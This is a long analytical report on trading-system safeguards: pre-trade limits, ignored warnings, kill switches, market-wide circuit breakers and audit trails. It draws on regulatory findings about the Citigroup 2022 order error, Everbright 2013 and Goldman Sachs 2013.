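Many people in the industry would say that a firm does not need to explain each decision its software makes, as long as it limits how much the software can lose. FMSB, a standards body run by financial firms, gives the fullest statement of this view in *AI in Trading* (2026). It expects attempts to explain complex models to reach practical limits, and recommends that firms focus on monitoring the models' output.

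Suppose a model forecasts prices for an execution algorithm. Before using it, the firm checks that the same inputs produce the same forecast. Afterwards, it can compare the forecasts with actual prices without knowing how the model makes its forecasts. Separate software applies pre-trade limits to orders before they reach the market. If these limits work, the firm knows the most it can lose, even if it cannot explain its trades.

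Banks already limit a successful trader's positions without asking him to explain every hunch, and firms can treat algorithms in much the same way. Knight's failure is the best case for this view, since a working limit would have stopped the orders whether or not anyone remembered Power Peg.

Most of the high-frequency firms in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a report by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, thought supervisors should judge an algorithm by its orders and trades, not by how it arrived at them. AFM disagreed in part, because if an algorithm seems to be disrupting the market, someone has to explain its behaviour before anyone can judge whether the trading was legitimate. It expects firms to be able to say why they sent their orders.

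A firm cannot use a size limit to distinguish manipulative orders from honest ones, because both can be equally large. A size limit also does not protect clients from unfair treatment. FMSB gives the example of a model that reads a firm's emails and trading records and recommends a worse price for a particular client. The firm may be unable to explain the recommendation, and so unable to show that it treated the client fairly, even though its own losses are under control.

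Engineers in other industries also rely on protection systems, but they usually understand what they are protecting. *Computer trading and systemic risk* (Bloomfield and Wetherilt, 2012) compares financial markets with nuclear power. A reactor's shutdown rules can be fairly simple because engineers have modelled the reactor and know which conditions lead to an accident. Markets are only partly observable, and researchers still disagree about whether a market looks any different just before a crash, so it is much harder to know where to set protective limits.

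Nuclear engineers also decide in advance how often a protection system may fail when it is needed, and how often it may shut the plant down for no reason. Bloomfield and Wetherilt found no formal equivalent in finance. The difference matters when a firm relies on several checks. If two checks each miss one bad order in 100, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same order only once in 10,000. But if every miss comes from a wrong price that both checks use, they will fail together and still miss one in 100. A firm has to understand its checks to know which figure applies.

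FMSB accepts that its argument would no longer hold if a system traded without human supervision or if firms used AI in the controls themselves. It observes neither in wholesale markets today.

Other evidence, such as large losses in which every order stayed within its limits, could count against the argument sooner. AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma already seem to provide examples. A defender could reply that those firms monitored too little, since checking industry exposure or stored parameters would have revealed the faults. That is fair, but someone has to understand a model fairly well to know to check these things.

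A whole market could also be damaged while each firm stays within its own limits. If 200 firms may each sell £5 million of the same share, together they can sell £1 billion of it in a few minutes without any of them breaking a limit. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* warns that interactions between models can create self-reinforcing feedback loops. The Flash Crash was an example of such a loop, with much simpler software.

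Frequent repeat faults at firms that restarted without finding the cause would also count against the argument. One firm interviewed by the Chicago Fed had a second runaway algorithm after a faulty repair, but one case is little evidence of the general rate. Trading firms could settle the question by comparing their incident records, though they have little reason to publish them.

The argument would be stronger if firms could show that their limits regularly stop faulty orders. The practitioners in *Insights into UK investment firms’ efforts to comply with MiFID II* said little about their limits on price and order size. The study suggests that the limits may be uncontroversial, or that firms may have set them so loosely that they rarely block an order.

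## Do order limits and warnings stop bad orders?

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion of them. The firm's soft blocks, which the trader could override, stopped none of the order. Its hard blocks stopped more than half, but even a loose limit should have stopped all of it.

Two British regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated and each published a final notice. They fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The PRA supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms. This was its first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

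### What each limit checks

Pre-trade limits differ in what they check and where they sit on an order's path:

| Limit | What it checks | Where it usually sits | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | The value or number of shares in one order | Order management system, router or exchange | Thousands of orders of acceptable size |
| Basket size | The total value of orders sent together | Order management system | The same basket sent many times |
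| Price | How far the price is from the market's | Algorithm, router or exchange | Far too many shares at a fair price |
| Total exposure | The position of a trader, a desk or the whole firm | Router, risk system or clearing firm | Wrong trades that leave the total small |

Some mistakes break several limits at once. In December 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan who was supposed to sell one share for 610,000 yen instead offered 610,000 shares at 1 yen each. Six months earlier, a trader at Fubon Securities in Taiwan had entered an order for 8 billion instead of 80 million. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* lists both cases and classes the second as an error of quantity alone. These errors are harder for an exchange to recognise, because somebody might really want to buy that much.

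Order-size limits are weak protection against oversized baskets because they apply to each stock separately, so the total allowed grows with the number of stocks. Citigroup's basket contained 349 stocks, and the limit on each was $2 billion, so in principle a basket of $698 billion could have passed.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

On a UK bank holiday, the London trader was hedging part of a client's trade in futures on a world share index, which meant selling a basket of European shares. A spreadsheet tool that traders could use to work out a basket's contents was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into PTE, the order management system.

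PTE had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth about $7,684.

The trader checked the size before going on. The field they looked at multiplied the number of units by the previous day's closing price, which came from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so PTE used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

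At 08:56, PTE opened a warning window containing 711 messages. It showed only 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken about 40 screenfuls. The PRA counted 65 hard-block messages among them, and the other 646 were soft warnings. The trader could only cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down.

The soft block on the whole basket, which Citigroup had set at $100 million, should have produced the most useful warning. But the warning was at the bottom of the list and did not give the basket's value. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", where "wave notional" was the firm's name for the basket's total value. Missing data had therefore undermined two separate checks on the same number, the kind of shared weakness that Bloomfield and Wetherilt warned about.

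A short final confirmation window then appeared. It correctly showed the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

### Where the $444 billion went

The FCA traced the basket through the firm's systems:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
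| Refused by that system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The published totals differ because they cover different stages. The FCA's press release says that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of orders and let $189 billion through. Both regulators' notices also say that $196 billion reached the algorithmic system. That system then refused seven orders worth $7 billion because data was missing or a market was closed for the holiday. Citigroup's size limits therefore blocked $248 billion of the $255 billion.

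The last two rows add up to $1.4 billion less than the $189 billion above them. The shares sold were worth the same amount, so the rows may leave out what had already traded, although rounding could also explain the gap.

Even the $248 billion figure overstates what the hard blocks achieved. The trader had chosen a volume-weighted average price algorithm, which spread the order over the day. In just under 14 minutes, it sold $1.4 billion, or about 0.7% of what it had received. At the same pace, the blocked orders would have added about $1.8 billion in sales. The hard blocks therefore probably cut the damage by a little more than half.

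The slow algorithm may have prevented more harm than any of the limits, although its purpose was to get a good price. A trader in a hurry could have picked a faster algorithm.

Most of the 242 suspensions came from a limit on how quickly the system could send messages. Like the slow algorithm, this limit worked without anyone having to predict a typing mistake. But nearly all the orders had sold some shares before the trader cancelled them.

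Citigroup sold about 24 times as much as the trader intended. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close. The firm lost $48 million.

### How high should a limit be?

The $444 billion basket contained 349 orders, which averaged about $1.27 billion each. The basket was more than 7,000 times too large, but the average order was still well under the limit of $2 billion per stock. Larger companies make up more of an index, so some orders were far bigger than average, and PTE blocked 58 of them for exceeding $2 billion or 200 million shares. The 291 that got through averaged about $670 million.

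Three days later, Citigroup cut the limit per stock to $250 million. That would have caught many more of the orders, though perhaps not all, since the order for any stock that made up less than 0.056% of the basket would have been under $250 million. Even within the new limit, 349 orders of $250 million each would add up to $87 billion.

A limit on the whole basket would have worked much better. The FCA found that it would have cancelled the entire order, and both regulators call this kind of limit the primary protection against entering a basket of the wrong size. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion. London did not get its own $4 billion limit until 13 May 2022, 11 days after the mistake.

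Even that limit is 69 times the size of the trade the trader intended. If the trader had added a zero and entered $580 million, the order would have averaged $1.7 million per stock and easily passed the new dollar limits. Citigroup could set the limit lower, but the client trade that morning gave the desk more than $1 billion of exposure, so a $500 million basket limit might regularly have blocked genuine business. A hard block high enough to allow the largest genuine trade can catch only very large mistakes, so catching smaller ones depends on soft blocks and the people who read them.

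Firms can narrow the gap by comparing each order with the stock's average daily volume. A $200 million order is a tenth of a day's trading in a stock that trades $2 billion a day, but two days' trading in one that trades $100 million. Citigroup had a hard block at 95% of average daily volume, but only for orders that bypassed its algorithms. The FCA found that the same block on algorithmic orders would have stopped every order in the basket.

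A limit can also go out of date. Citigroup's algorithmic system suspended trading in a stock if its price moved more than a set percentage from its price when the order arrived. For years that limit was 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the firm raised it to 15%. This was reasonable, because a 5% limit would have kept interrupting legitimate orders, but nobody reviewed the new limit for the next 26 months.

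On 2 May 2022 this control suspended eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The index was down about 4%, so few stocks had moved 15%, but presumably many more had moved 5%. Both regulators concluded the old setting would have reduced the sales, and Citigroup restored it within days.

### Why nobody acted on the alerts

False alarms may help explain why the trader clicked through 711 warnings and a correct total. A hypothetical desk might send 50,000 baskets a year, of which 5,000 set off a soft warning and five contain a serious typing error. Even if all five errors set off a warning, 999 of every 1,000 warnings are about orders that somebody intended. A trader who overrides every warning without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time and save hours of work.

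Something like this seems to have happened at Citigroup. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a PTE warning about price limits and sent a basket that traded unusually slowly. A software update had wrongly applied a price limit for client orders to the firm's own orders, and nobody had told the desk. The trader said such warnings appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. The loss was minor, but the incident was good evidence that traders had learned to dismiss the warnings.

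A firm can discover this by recording how often traders override soft blocks and whether they had good reason to. Citigroup's internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody in the European business was keeping such records for PTE.

Citigroup's algorithmic system also produced 284 alerts in six seconds as the orders entered it, one for each order, because every order exceeded $25 million. The team that normally monitored these alerts was short-staffed, with one post vacant for a year. It had handed over to another desk at 08:48 because of planned leave, eight minutes before the warning window opened. The covering desk usually looked after outside clients.

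Those clients were calling to ask why the market was falling. Staff on the desk phoned other traders at the firm and searched the newswires to find out, while their own monitoring system held 284 alerts linking the orders to a single desk and trader. The staff learned the reason from a senior manager after the trader had cancelled the order.

A third team watched for disorderly trading across all the firm's markets. Its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. (The FCA in places describes these as alerts about large orders, but the numbers fit only the suspensions.) The filter hid most of the value at risk, though filtering is a sensible response to too many alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

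The trader found the mistake by luck rather than through any of the roughly 1,200 alerts. At 09:07 they opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. They expected to see a long position of $1.075 billion but saw a short position of $800 million that was growing fast. This mismatch led them back to PTE, where they found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

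### What Citigroup already knew

The missing basket limit was one gap in controls that supervisors and auditors had criticised for years. In August 2020 the PRA wrote to several firms about trading controls and stressed the need for automatic blocks on large trades. That month, Citigroup's auditors warned that mistaken orders might go through and "potentially cause market disruption". In March 2021 the firm assessed itself against the PRA's letter, found weaknesses under all 11 headings, and drew up 59 corrective actions.

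Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes, including 31 increases, to the maximum trade size in a system that quoted prices to clients. The traders did not know they needed a committee's approval.

In January 2021 Citigroup switched off some checks in its order router because another system was already performing them. A software bug also switched off the router's check for duplicate orders. Nobody noticed for four months, partly because the alerts that would have revealed the problem came from the disabled check. In May the router began sending orders for one stock at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed at 14:27, but Citigroup's staff didn't stop the orders until 14:45. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 orders, of which roughly 650,000, at that rate, came after the exchange noticed.

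The firm reviewed its limits every year using a list. An external review in 2022 found that the list left out PTE's limits on price and daily volume, so a reviewer working from it would not have checked them.

These warnings were less clear at the time than they look now. None that the PRA describes seems to have mentioned the missing basket limit. Citigroup also fixed most of the problems its auditors raised during the period. In November 2020, auditors judged that the automatic checks in the electronic execution business, and the monitoring of their alerts, were working well. Staff in that business missed the alerts 18 months later, but the auditors may have been right that the checks and monitoring worked on an ordinary day with a full team.

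### The order generator at Everbright

On 16 August 2013, Everbright Securities, a large Chinese broker, had a limit that should have stopped its error almost at once. The firm was trading its own money, looking for small gaps between the price of an exchange-traded fund and the prices of the shares in it. Before the market opened, staff had set the trader's limit for the day at 80 million yuan.

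At 11:05 the firm's software generated 26,082 unintended orders in two seconds and sent them to the Shanghai exchange. The orders totaled 23.4 billion yuan, more than 290 times the limit, and 7.27 billion yuan worth of them traded. The main share index rose 5.96% within about two minutes.

The figures come from the firm's own report and the findings of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策* (roughly, "Defects in internal control and risk management, and how to prevent them"), a teaching case by Zhang Qiang of Northwest Normal University, reproduces both. One part of Everbright's system generated orders, and the other checked them against the available money and sent them on. The first part had a fault that could produce unwanted orders in certain conditions. The second did not properly check the money available for high-speed market orders, which trade at whatever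 price is on offer. The CSRC found that one fault had set off the other. Its initial inquiry found no human error, according to NAFMII (2013), a Chinese financial industry body.

Everbright's limit could block orders, unlike the limit on Knight's holding account, but it failed for the type of order that the faulty software produced. A firm that tested the limit only with other types of order would have believed that it worked.

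The exchange had limits too, and all of Everbright's orders complied with them. The orders averaged about 900,000 yuan each. The Shanghai Stock Exchange pointed out that 7 billion yuan of purchases from one broker would look much the same if 100,000 of its customers had each spent 70,000 yuan. The exchange's computers could not easily separate a broker's own orders from its customers' at that stage. The exchange checked sales in advance but relied on brokers and custodian banks to check that buyers could pay. For Everbright's own trading, the exchange was therefore relying on the check that had failed.

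Price rules helped more. A market order in Shanghai could trade only at the five best prices available, and the exchange cancelled whatever was left. No share could rise more than 10% in a day, and Zhang reports that the shares of 71 large companies reached that limit. These rules are probably a large part of the reason that less than a third of the orders, by value, traded.

The exchange's monitoring system normally produced more than 100 alerts a day, and staff passed on fewer than 1,000 a year for investigation. That morning, they identified Everbright's account within about a minute. When they phoned at 11:07, the people they reached were either out of the office or did not know enough to explain. Everbright says its trader had noticed the strange totals by then, cancelled orders in bulk and shut down the order generator. However, the headline of Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull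 Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) suggests that the firm had to cut the power to stop the orders.

By noon Everbright suspected its trading system but could not identify the fault. But it knew that its own mistake had pushed up the market, while other investors were trading on rumours of government reforms. Over lunch, executives decided to sell index futures and convert some of the shares into funds that they could sell the same day. They began before Everbright disclosed the mistake to the public at about 14:20, and the CSRC ruled that this was insider trading. It fined the firm 523 million yuan and banned four executives from the industry for life. The head of the trading unit sued the regulator and lost, according to Asian Legal Business.

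Everbright's later account of the cause may be unreliable. Zhang repeats media reports that investigators found the firm's programmers had altered the software four times that night, possibly to shift the blame to the supplier of the second part.

### What staff can learn from a blocked order

A hard block usually shows the trader a message with the limit and the number that exceeded it. If the cause was a typing mistake, those two numbers can be nearly enough to explain the block. A trader who reads that a $444 billion basket has exceeded a $4 billion limit will soon look for the field that was filled in incorrectly.

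The FCA is probably right that a hard block on the basket would have cancelled the Citigroup trader's order, since the soft block was triggered despite the missing data. But the soft block's message could not give the basket's total. A hard block with the same message would have prevented all the sales, but it might have left the trader wondering what was wrong with the basket.

When faulty software causes a bad order, staff learn much less from a block. If Everbright's limit had worked, staff would have learned that a trader had tried to spend more than 80 million yuan. They would still have had to find the fault in the order generator, and they might have spent the first hour questioning the trader.

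In May 2018 Citigroup staff did not understand why an exchange had blocked two of their orders, and their response made the problem worse. A client wanted to move its shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares in the same company at the closing price. The two orders would have cancelled each other out, but each exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million per order, so the exchange rejected both.

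The staff who handled rejected orders saw the message about the purchase first. Nobody had told them about the sale, and their monitoring system did not link the two. They split the purchase into smaller orders, as the message seemed to require, and entered 2,000,000 shares in the closing auction with no price limit. They saw the rejected sale only after the auction was over. The purchase had pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

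## Do kill switches and trading halts contain the damage?

A pre-trade limit blocks an order but leaves the algorithm running. When bad orders get past the limits, as $189 billion of Citigroup's did, somebody has to stop the program sending them. If the firm can't, an exchange may have to cut off the firm or halt trading for everyone.

### What happens when someone uses a kill switch

The process starts with a decision to stop, which either a person or a program can make. RTS 6 requires at least one automatic trigger. The firm must count how many times a strategy has repeated, and after a set number, its system must shut down until a designated staff member turns it back on.

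The next decision is how much trading to stop. *Emergency Controls*, a guide to the cancellation screen made by the trading-software company CQG, lists eight options, including cancelling all orders from one customer, one trader or one algorithm. The user can limit the request to buy orders or sell orders, and then has to confirm it.

The software then sends cancellations to the exchanges. Some orders may trade before their cancellations arrive. A complete switch also blocks new orders, because otherwise a faulty algorithm could replace the cancelled ones immediately. The firm still has work to do afterwards:

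| What the firm has | What the switch does | What staff still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open orders | Cancels those that have not yet traded | Check with each exchange which ones traded |
| Shares or futures it has already bought | Nothing | Decide whether to keep or sell them |
| A half-finished hedge | Cancels the unfinished half | Complete the hedge another way, or undo it |
| A stop order that limits a loss | Cancels it along with the rest | Watch the position and replace the order |

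Suppose an arbitrage firm is buying £10 million of index futures and selling £10 million of the underlying shares. It has bought all the futures but sold only £6 million of the shares when a technician uses the kill switch. The remaining £4 million of futures has no hedge. If the market falls 5% before the firm can trade again, it loses £200,000 on a trade that should have carried almost no risk.

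Under RTS 6, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its open orders on any or all trading venues. The article on kill switches covers only cancellation, but under a separate article on business continuity, the firm must also have a policy on when to use the switch, a way to shut down the algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and arrangements for managing the remaining orders and positions. It must test these arrangements every year.

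These duties can conflict, because a large firm may disrupt the market by leaving it suddenly. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) lets firms use gradual procedures and several separate switches, as long as a single decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them. A firm with five trading systems may therefore have a separate switch for each, provided that one approval is enough to use them all.

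Exchanges began introducing their own switches after Knight's failure in 2012. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders when the member asks because it cannot delete them itself, when the order book contains mistaken duplicates, or when the venue or a regulator has suspended trading. CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019), which covers its BrokerTec venues, also allows cancellation at a clearing house's request.

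An exchange's kill switch can work even if the firm's own systems have failed or, as at Knight, the firm has no procedure for disconnecting them. But it stops only the firm's orders on that exchange, and the exchange's staff cannot see whether an order they cancel is half of a hedge.

### The blocks that Goldman Sachs lifted

On 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs had automatic blocks that detected a flood of mistaken orders, but an employee kept lifting them.

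The orders were for options, contracts that give the owner the right to buy or sell shares, usually 100 per contract, at a set price. Goldman recorded trades it might be willing to make as "axes". An axe was supposed to stay inside the firm's matching program until a suitable customer order arrived, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a lawyer's summary of the case.

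The SEC (2015) found that a configuration error at Goldman Sachs turned axes, which are indications of interest in trading, into live orders, all priced at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to options exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports that Goldman had switched to a new system the day before without telling Mission Control, the unit that monitored its options trading.

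Goldman's price checks were much looser before the open than during regular hours. The regular settings would have intercepted thousands of the $1 orders. A second control blocked outgoing orders when the message rate passed a limit, and these blocks triggered. An employee in Mission Control lifted several of them, and staff went on lifting blocks until two minutes after the open. The employee believed he had the authority to do so and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

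His mistake is easier to understand if he didn't know about the new system. A burst of messages can come from a busy market or a faulty program, and a block doesn't show which. But when the same block kept triggering, he had reason to find out. The SEC also blamed the firm, because it had not properly circulated its policy on the blocks and the staff responsible did not fully understand it.

Before the market opened, Goldman stopped creating the orders and began cancelling them, but too slowly. Within minutes of the open, about 1.5 million contracts traded, covering 150 million shares.

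Goldman could have lost $500 million, or about $3.33 per share, but exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under their rules on clearly erroneous trades, which reduced the loss to about $38 million. Better Markets' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013) cites an unnamed source who said that about 80% of the mistaken contracts on the New York Stock Exchange's two options platforms were cancelled.

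After Goldman's own controls failed, the cancellations and price adjustments removed more than 92% of the potential loss. This remedy depends on the mistake being obvious. A price of $1 was plainly wrong for many of the options, but the prices of Knight's trades were less extreme, so the exchange let most of them stand.

Cancellation can also move losses to other people. Suppose a trader pays $1 for one of Goldman's options, which gives her the right to buy 100 shares, and sells shares short as a hedge. If the exchange then cancels the option trade, she still has the short position and will lose money if the shares rise. Goldman's $38 million doesn't include such losses.

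Under RTS 6, a later European regulation, firms may send orders that their controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk managers must check the request and a designated person must authorise it. At Goldman, such a rule would at least have required somebody to ask what the orders were for, although a risk manager might not have known about the new system either.

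Goldman paid a $7 million penalty. The SEC also found that the firm calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to stop orders when it exceeded its own limit. This weakness did not contribute to the August error.

Automatic stops can also fail without anyone lifting them. The CFTC found that a Goldman control meant to suspend trading in volatile conditions malfunctioned on 29 December 2017, while the firm was handling a customer's large futures order in the last minutes of the day.

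### Halting a share or a whole market

During the Flash Crash, CME halted trading for five seconds just before the recovery. American regulators later added a safeguard for individual shares called limit up-limit down. Goldman Sachs (2017) told clients that it prevents trades outside a price band. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

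Trading halts had a hard test on Monday 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, an average of almost three each, so trading in many of them resumed and then stopped again.

Pausing one security can make another harder to trade. A market maker normally estimates the value of an exchange-traded fund from the prices of the shares the fund holds, and hedges by trading those shares. If some of them are paused, the estimate is less reliable and the hedge is incomplete, so the market maker has good reason to stop trading the fund. In *Revisiting Circuit Breakers in the Wake of Black Monday*, Murray had heard no complaints about the technology and thought the real debate was about how much intervention is appropriate and whether it works.

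Prices did not fall far enough that day to halt the whole market. Under rules in force since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

China introduced tighter limits in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The rule lasted four trading days. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, describe what happened there and in the earlier American halt of 1997, while Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, covers the halts of 2020:

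| Date | First halt | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 30 minutes, after a fall of about 4.5% | Prices reached the next trigger 24 minutes after reopening, and the market closed early |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 15 minutes, after a 5% fall | Prices reached the 7% trigger 7 minutes after reopening |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 15 minutes, after a 5% fall | The market closed for the day 30 minutes after opening, and the regulator suspended the rule |
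| US, March 2020 | 15 minutes, after a 7% fall, four times in 10 days | Prices never reached the 13% trigger |

The first three cases seem to count against halts, but the sellers may have been reacting to bad news that would have made them sell without a halt. The American market steadied the day after the 1997 halt, but that may have been because of the early close or because the selling had ended on its own.

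### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins. If enough of them sell, prices reach the trigger sooner. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

Chen and colleagues built a model in which the effect appears without panic or false information. The market has one stock, which pays a single dividend at the end of the day, and two groups of investors who disagree about how fast the dividend will grow. The more optimistic group borrows to buy extra stock. Trading stops for the rest of the day if the price falls to:

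trigger price = (1 − α) × opening price

With α set to 0.05, a 5% fall stops trading.

During a halt, the optimists can't sell stock if the news gets worse, so those who have borrowed might lose everything. The investors in the model will not accept any chance of that, so when the halt begins, the optimists hold only as much stock as they can afford without borrowing. The pessimists have to hold the rest, and will do so only at a price they consider low enough.

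For example, suppose the optimists would value the stock at £100 and the pessimists at £98. Without a halt, the price is roughly an average of the two, weighted by each group's wealth. At the moment of a halt, it is £98 regardless of their wealth:

| Pessimists' share of wealth | Price without a halt | Price at the halt | Extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £99.80 | £98.00 | £1.80 |
| 50% | £99.00 | £98.00 | £1.00 |
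| 90% | £98.20 | £98.00 | £0.20 |

Surprisingly, the halt lowers the price most when the pessimists have little money, because they would otherwise have had little influence on it.

The optimists start selling before the halt, which pushes the price towards the trigger. In one set of calculations with a 5% trigger, the stock's daily volatility reached 6% near the trigger, compared with a peak of about 3.2% without a halt rule. A regulator who chose a trigger using price data from before the rule existed would therefore underestimate how often the market would reach it.

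Halts also help in the model by making the largest daily price swings less likely, although medium-sized swings become more common. A bigger limitation is that the model's market works perfectly before the halt, so it leaves out the main reason for halting a real market, which is that traders may be panicking or using bad data. The result also depends on the optimists' borrowing. If they are rich enough to hold the whole market without loans, a halt can make prices higher and less volatile.

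*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches a similar result with a different model, and suggests triggering halts by volatility instead of price to weaken the effect.

The evidence from real markets is less clear. The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest trigger. Vereckey reports that as the distance shrank, trading volume increased and large falls became more likely relative to large rises. Volatility also rose, and rose faster closer to the trigger.

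These results fit the model, but bad news could produce a similar pattern. The market gets near a 7% trigger only after a large fall, when prices would probably be volatile even without a trigger. Few days in those years came close to it, so much of the most relevant evidence presumably comes from March 2020.

*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that in China the pull of individual shares towards their price ceilings increased six-fold, on one measure, when the index was within 3% of the market-wide trigger. This estimate comes from a small group of shares that had hit their ceilings during a market collapse. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concluded that the January 2016 halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

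By contrast, the World Federation of Exchanges' *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* reports that the American trading halts of March 2020 helped relieve pressure on the market. The federation represents exchanges, which operate the halts, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction as it approached the triggers and would probably have been fine without the halts, although this can't be tested.

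China's rule seems to have been badly designed, whether or not the magnet effect was strong. Chen recommends setting the trigger according to how much a market normally moves. If price changes followed a bell curve, the chance of touching a 5% fall during the day would be about twice the chance of ending the day at least 5% down. With a standard deviation of 1% a day, the market would almost never touch a 5% fall. With 2.5%, it would do so on about 4.6% of days, or 11 times a year. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so these figures are only a guide.

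The two Chinese triggers were also only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American ones, so a small further fall after the first halt was enough to close the market for the day.

### When one firm's caution harms the others

Kill switches create a similar problem on a smaller scale. In the Flash Crash, firms that paused to protect themselves made the whole market less stable. Min and Borch find the same conflict in the stop orders firms use to limit losses. These orders stay hidden until the price triggers them, so a firm cannot see how many others are waiting to sell.

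Suppose ten firms own the same share. The first will sell after a 2% fall, the second after 4%, and so on up to 20%. If each sale lowers the price by one percentage point, a 2% fall triggers only the first firm and the price settles 3% down. If each sale lowers the price by two points, the same 2% fall triggers all ten firms and the price ends 22% down. Every firm has followed a sensible rule in both cases. How far each sale lowers the price depends on how many buyers are in the market, which no firm can learn from its own software.

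The stricter duties that Min and Borch suggest for market makers have a precedent. The New York Stock Exchange's floor specialists once had to buy when prices were falling, and Min and Borch cite research suggesting that the few who remained in 2010 reduced some of the turmoil in the Flash Crash. Min and Borch also suggest that regulators consider limiting trading with borrowed money. That fits Chen and colleagues' model, in which investors who have borrowed rush to sell.

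### Who should be able to stop and restart trading?

Stopping is safest for a firm with small positions, no half-finished hedges and a small share of the market. A broker spreading a client's order over a day can usually stop for ten minutes at little cost. An arbitrageur halfway through a hedge may do better to block new trades but allow orders that complete existing hedges. This selective block works only if the firm's software still tracks its positions correctly, and Knight's position monitor did not.

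When the firm can stop safely, the person watching the orders should not need to be sure that something is wrong. If *C* is the cost of stopping, *L* is the further loss from letting a real fault continue, and *p* is the probability that the fault is real, stopping is worthwhile when:

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If a pause costs £20,000 in lost profit and a runaway algorithm could lose another £10 million, the firm should pause when the probability of a fault is above 0.2%. A trader who is 99% sure that everything is fine should still pause. Few traders will do so if they need a director's permission or expect their manager to blame them for the lost £20,000. The calculation leaves out the effect on other firms, which matters most when the firm is a large market maker.

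RTS 6 partly addresses access to the kill switch by requiring that compliance staff either have direct access or be able at all times to contact someone who does. Firms must also test their emergency contact procedures, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time and exchanges can reach the people monitoring the trading. But when the Shanghai exchange phoned Everbright in 2013, the firm's contacts could not explain its orders.

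Restarting should be harder than stopping, because a needless delay does little harm compared with repeating the fault. At Goldman, one employee could lift the blocks repeatedly without the options traders' approval. A better rule would let anyone monitoring the orders stop them, but require a second person who knows about recent software changes to agree to a restart. After a repetition counter shuts a system down, RTS 6 requires a designated person to re-enable it, but does not expressly require that person to have found the cause.

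After using its kill switch, a firm that complies with RTS 6 can identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each cancelled order. At Goldman, that list would have shown thousands of $1 orders and probably pointed to the matching program. Staff would still have had to find the configuration error that turned the axes into live orders.

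## Do audit trails restore understanding?

An audit trail records how each order began, where it went, what changed and whether it was cancelled. Investigators usually start with these records when they try to explain a failure.

### What one order leaves behind

Take the pension fund that wanted to buy 200,000 shares through a broker's algorithm. Suppose the algorithm sends a child order for 300 of them just after 10:00. The records might look like this:

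| Time | Who records it | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| 09:41:07.220 | Broker | Receives parent order P1 from the fund: buy 200,000 shares by the close |
| 10:04:12.310 | Broker | Creates child order C87 from P1: buy 300 shares at up to $40.02 |
| 10:04:12.311 | Broker | Sends C87 to the exchange |
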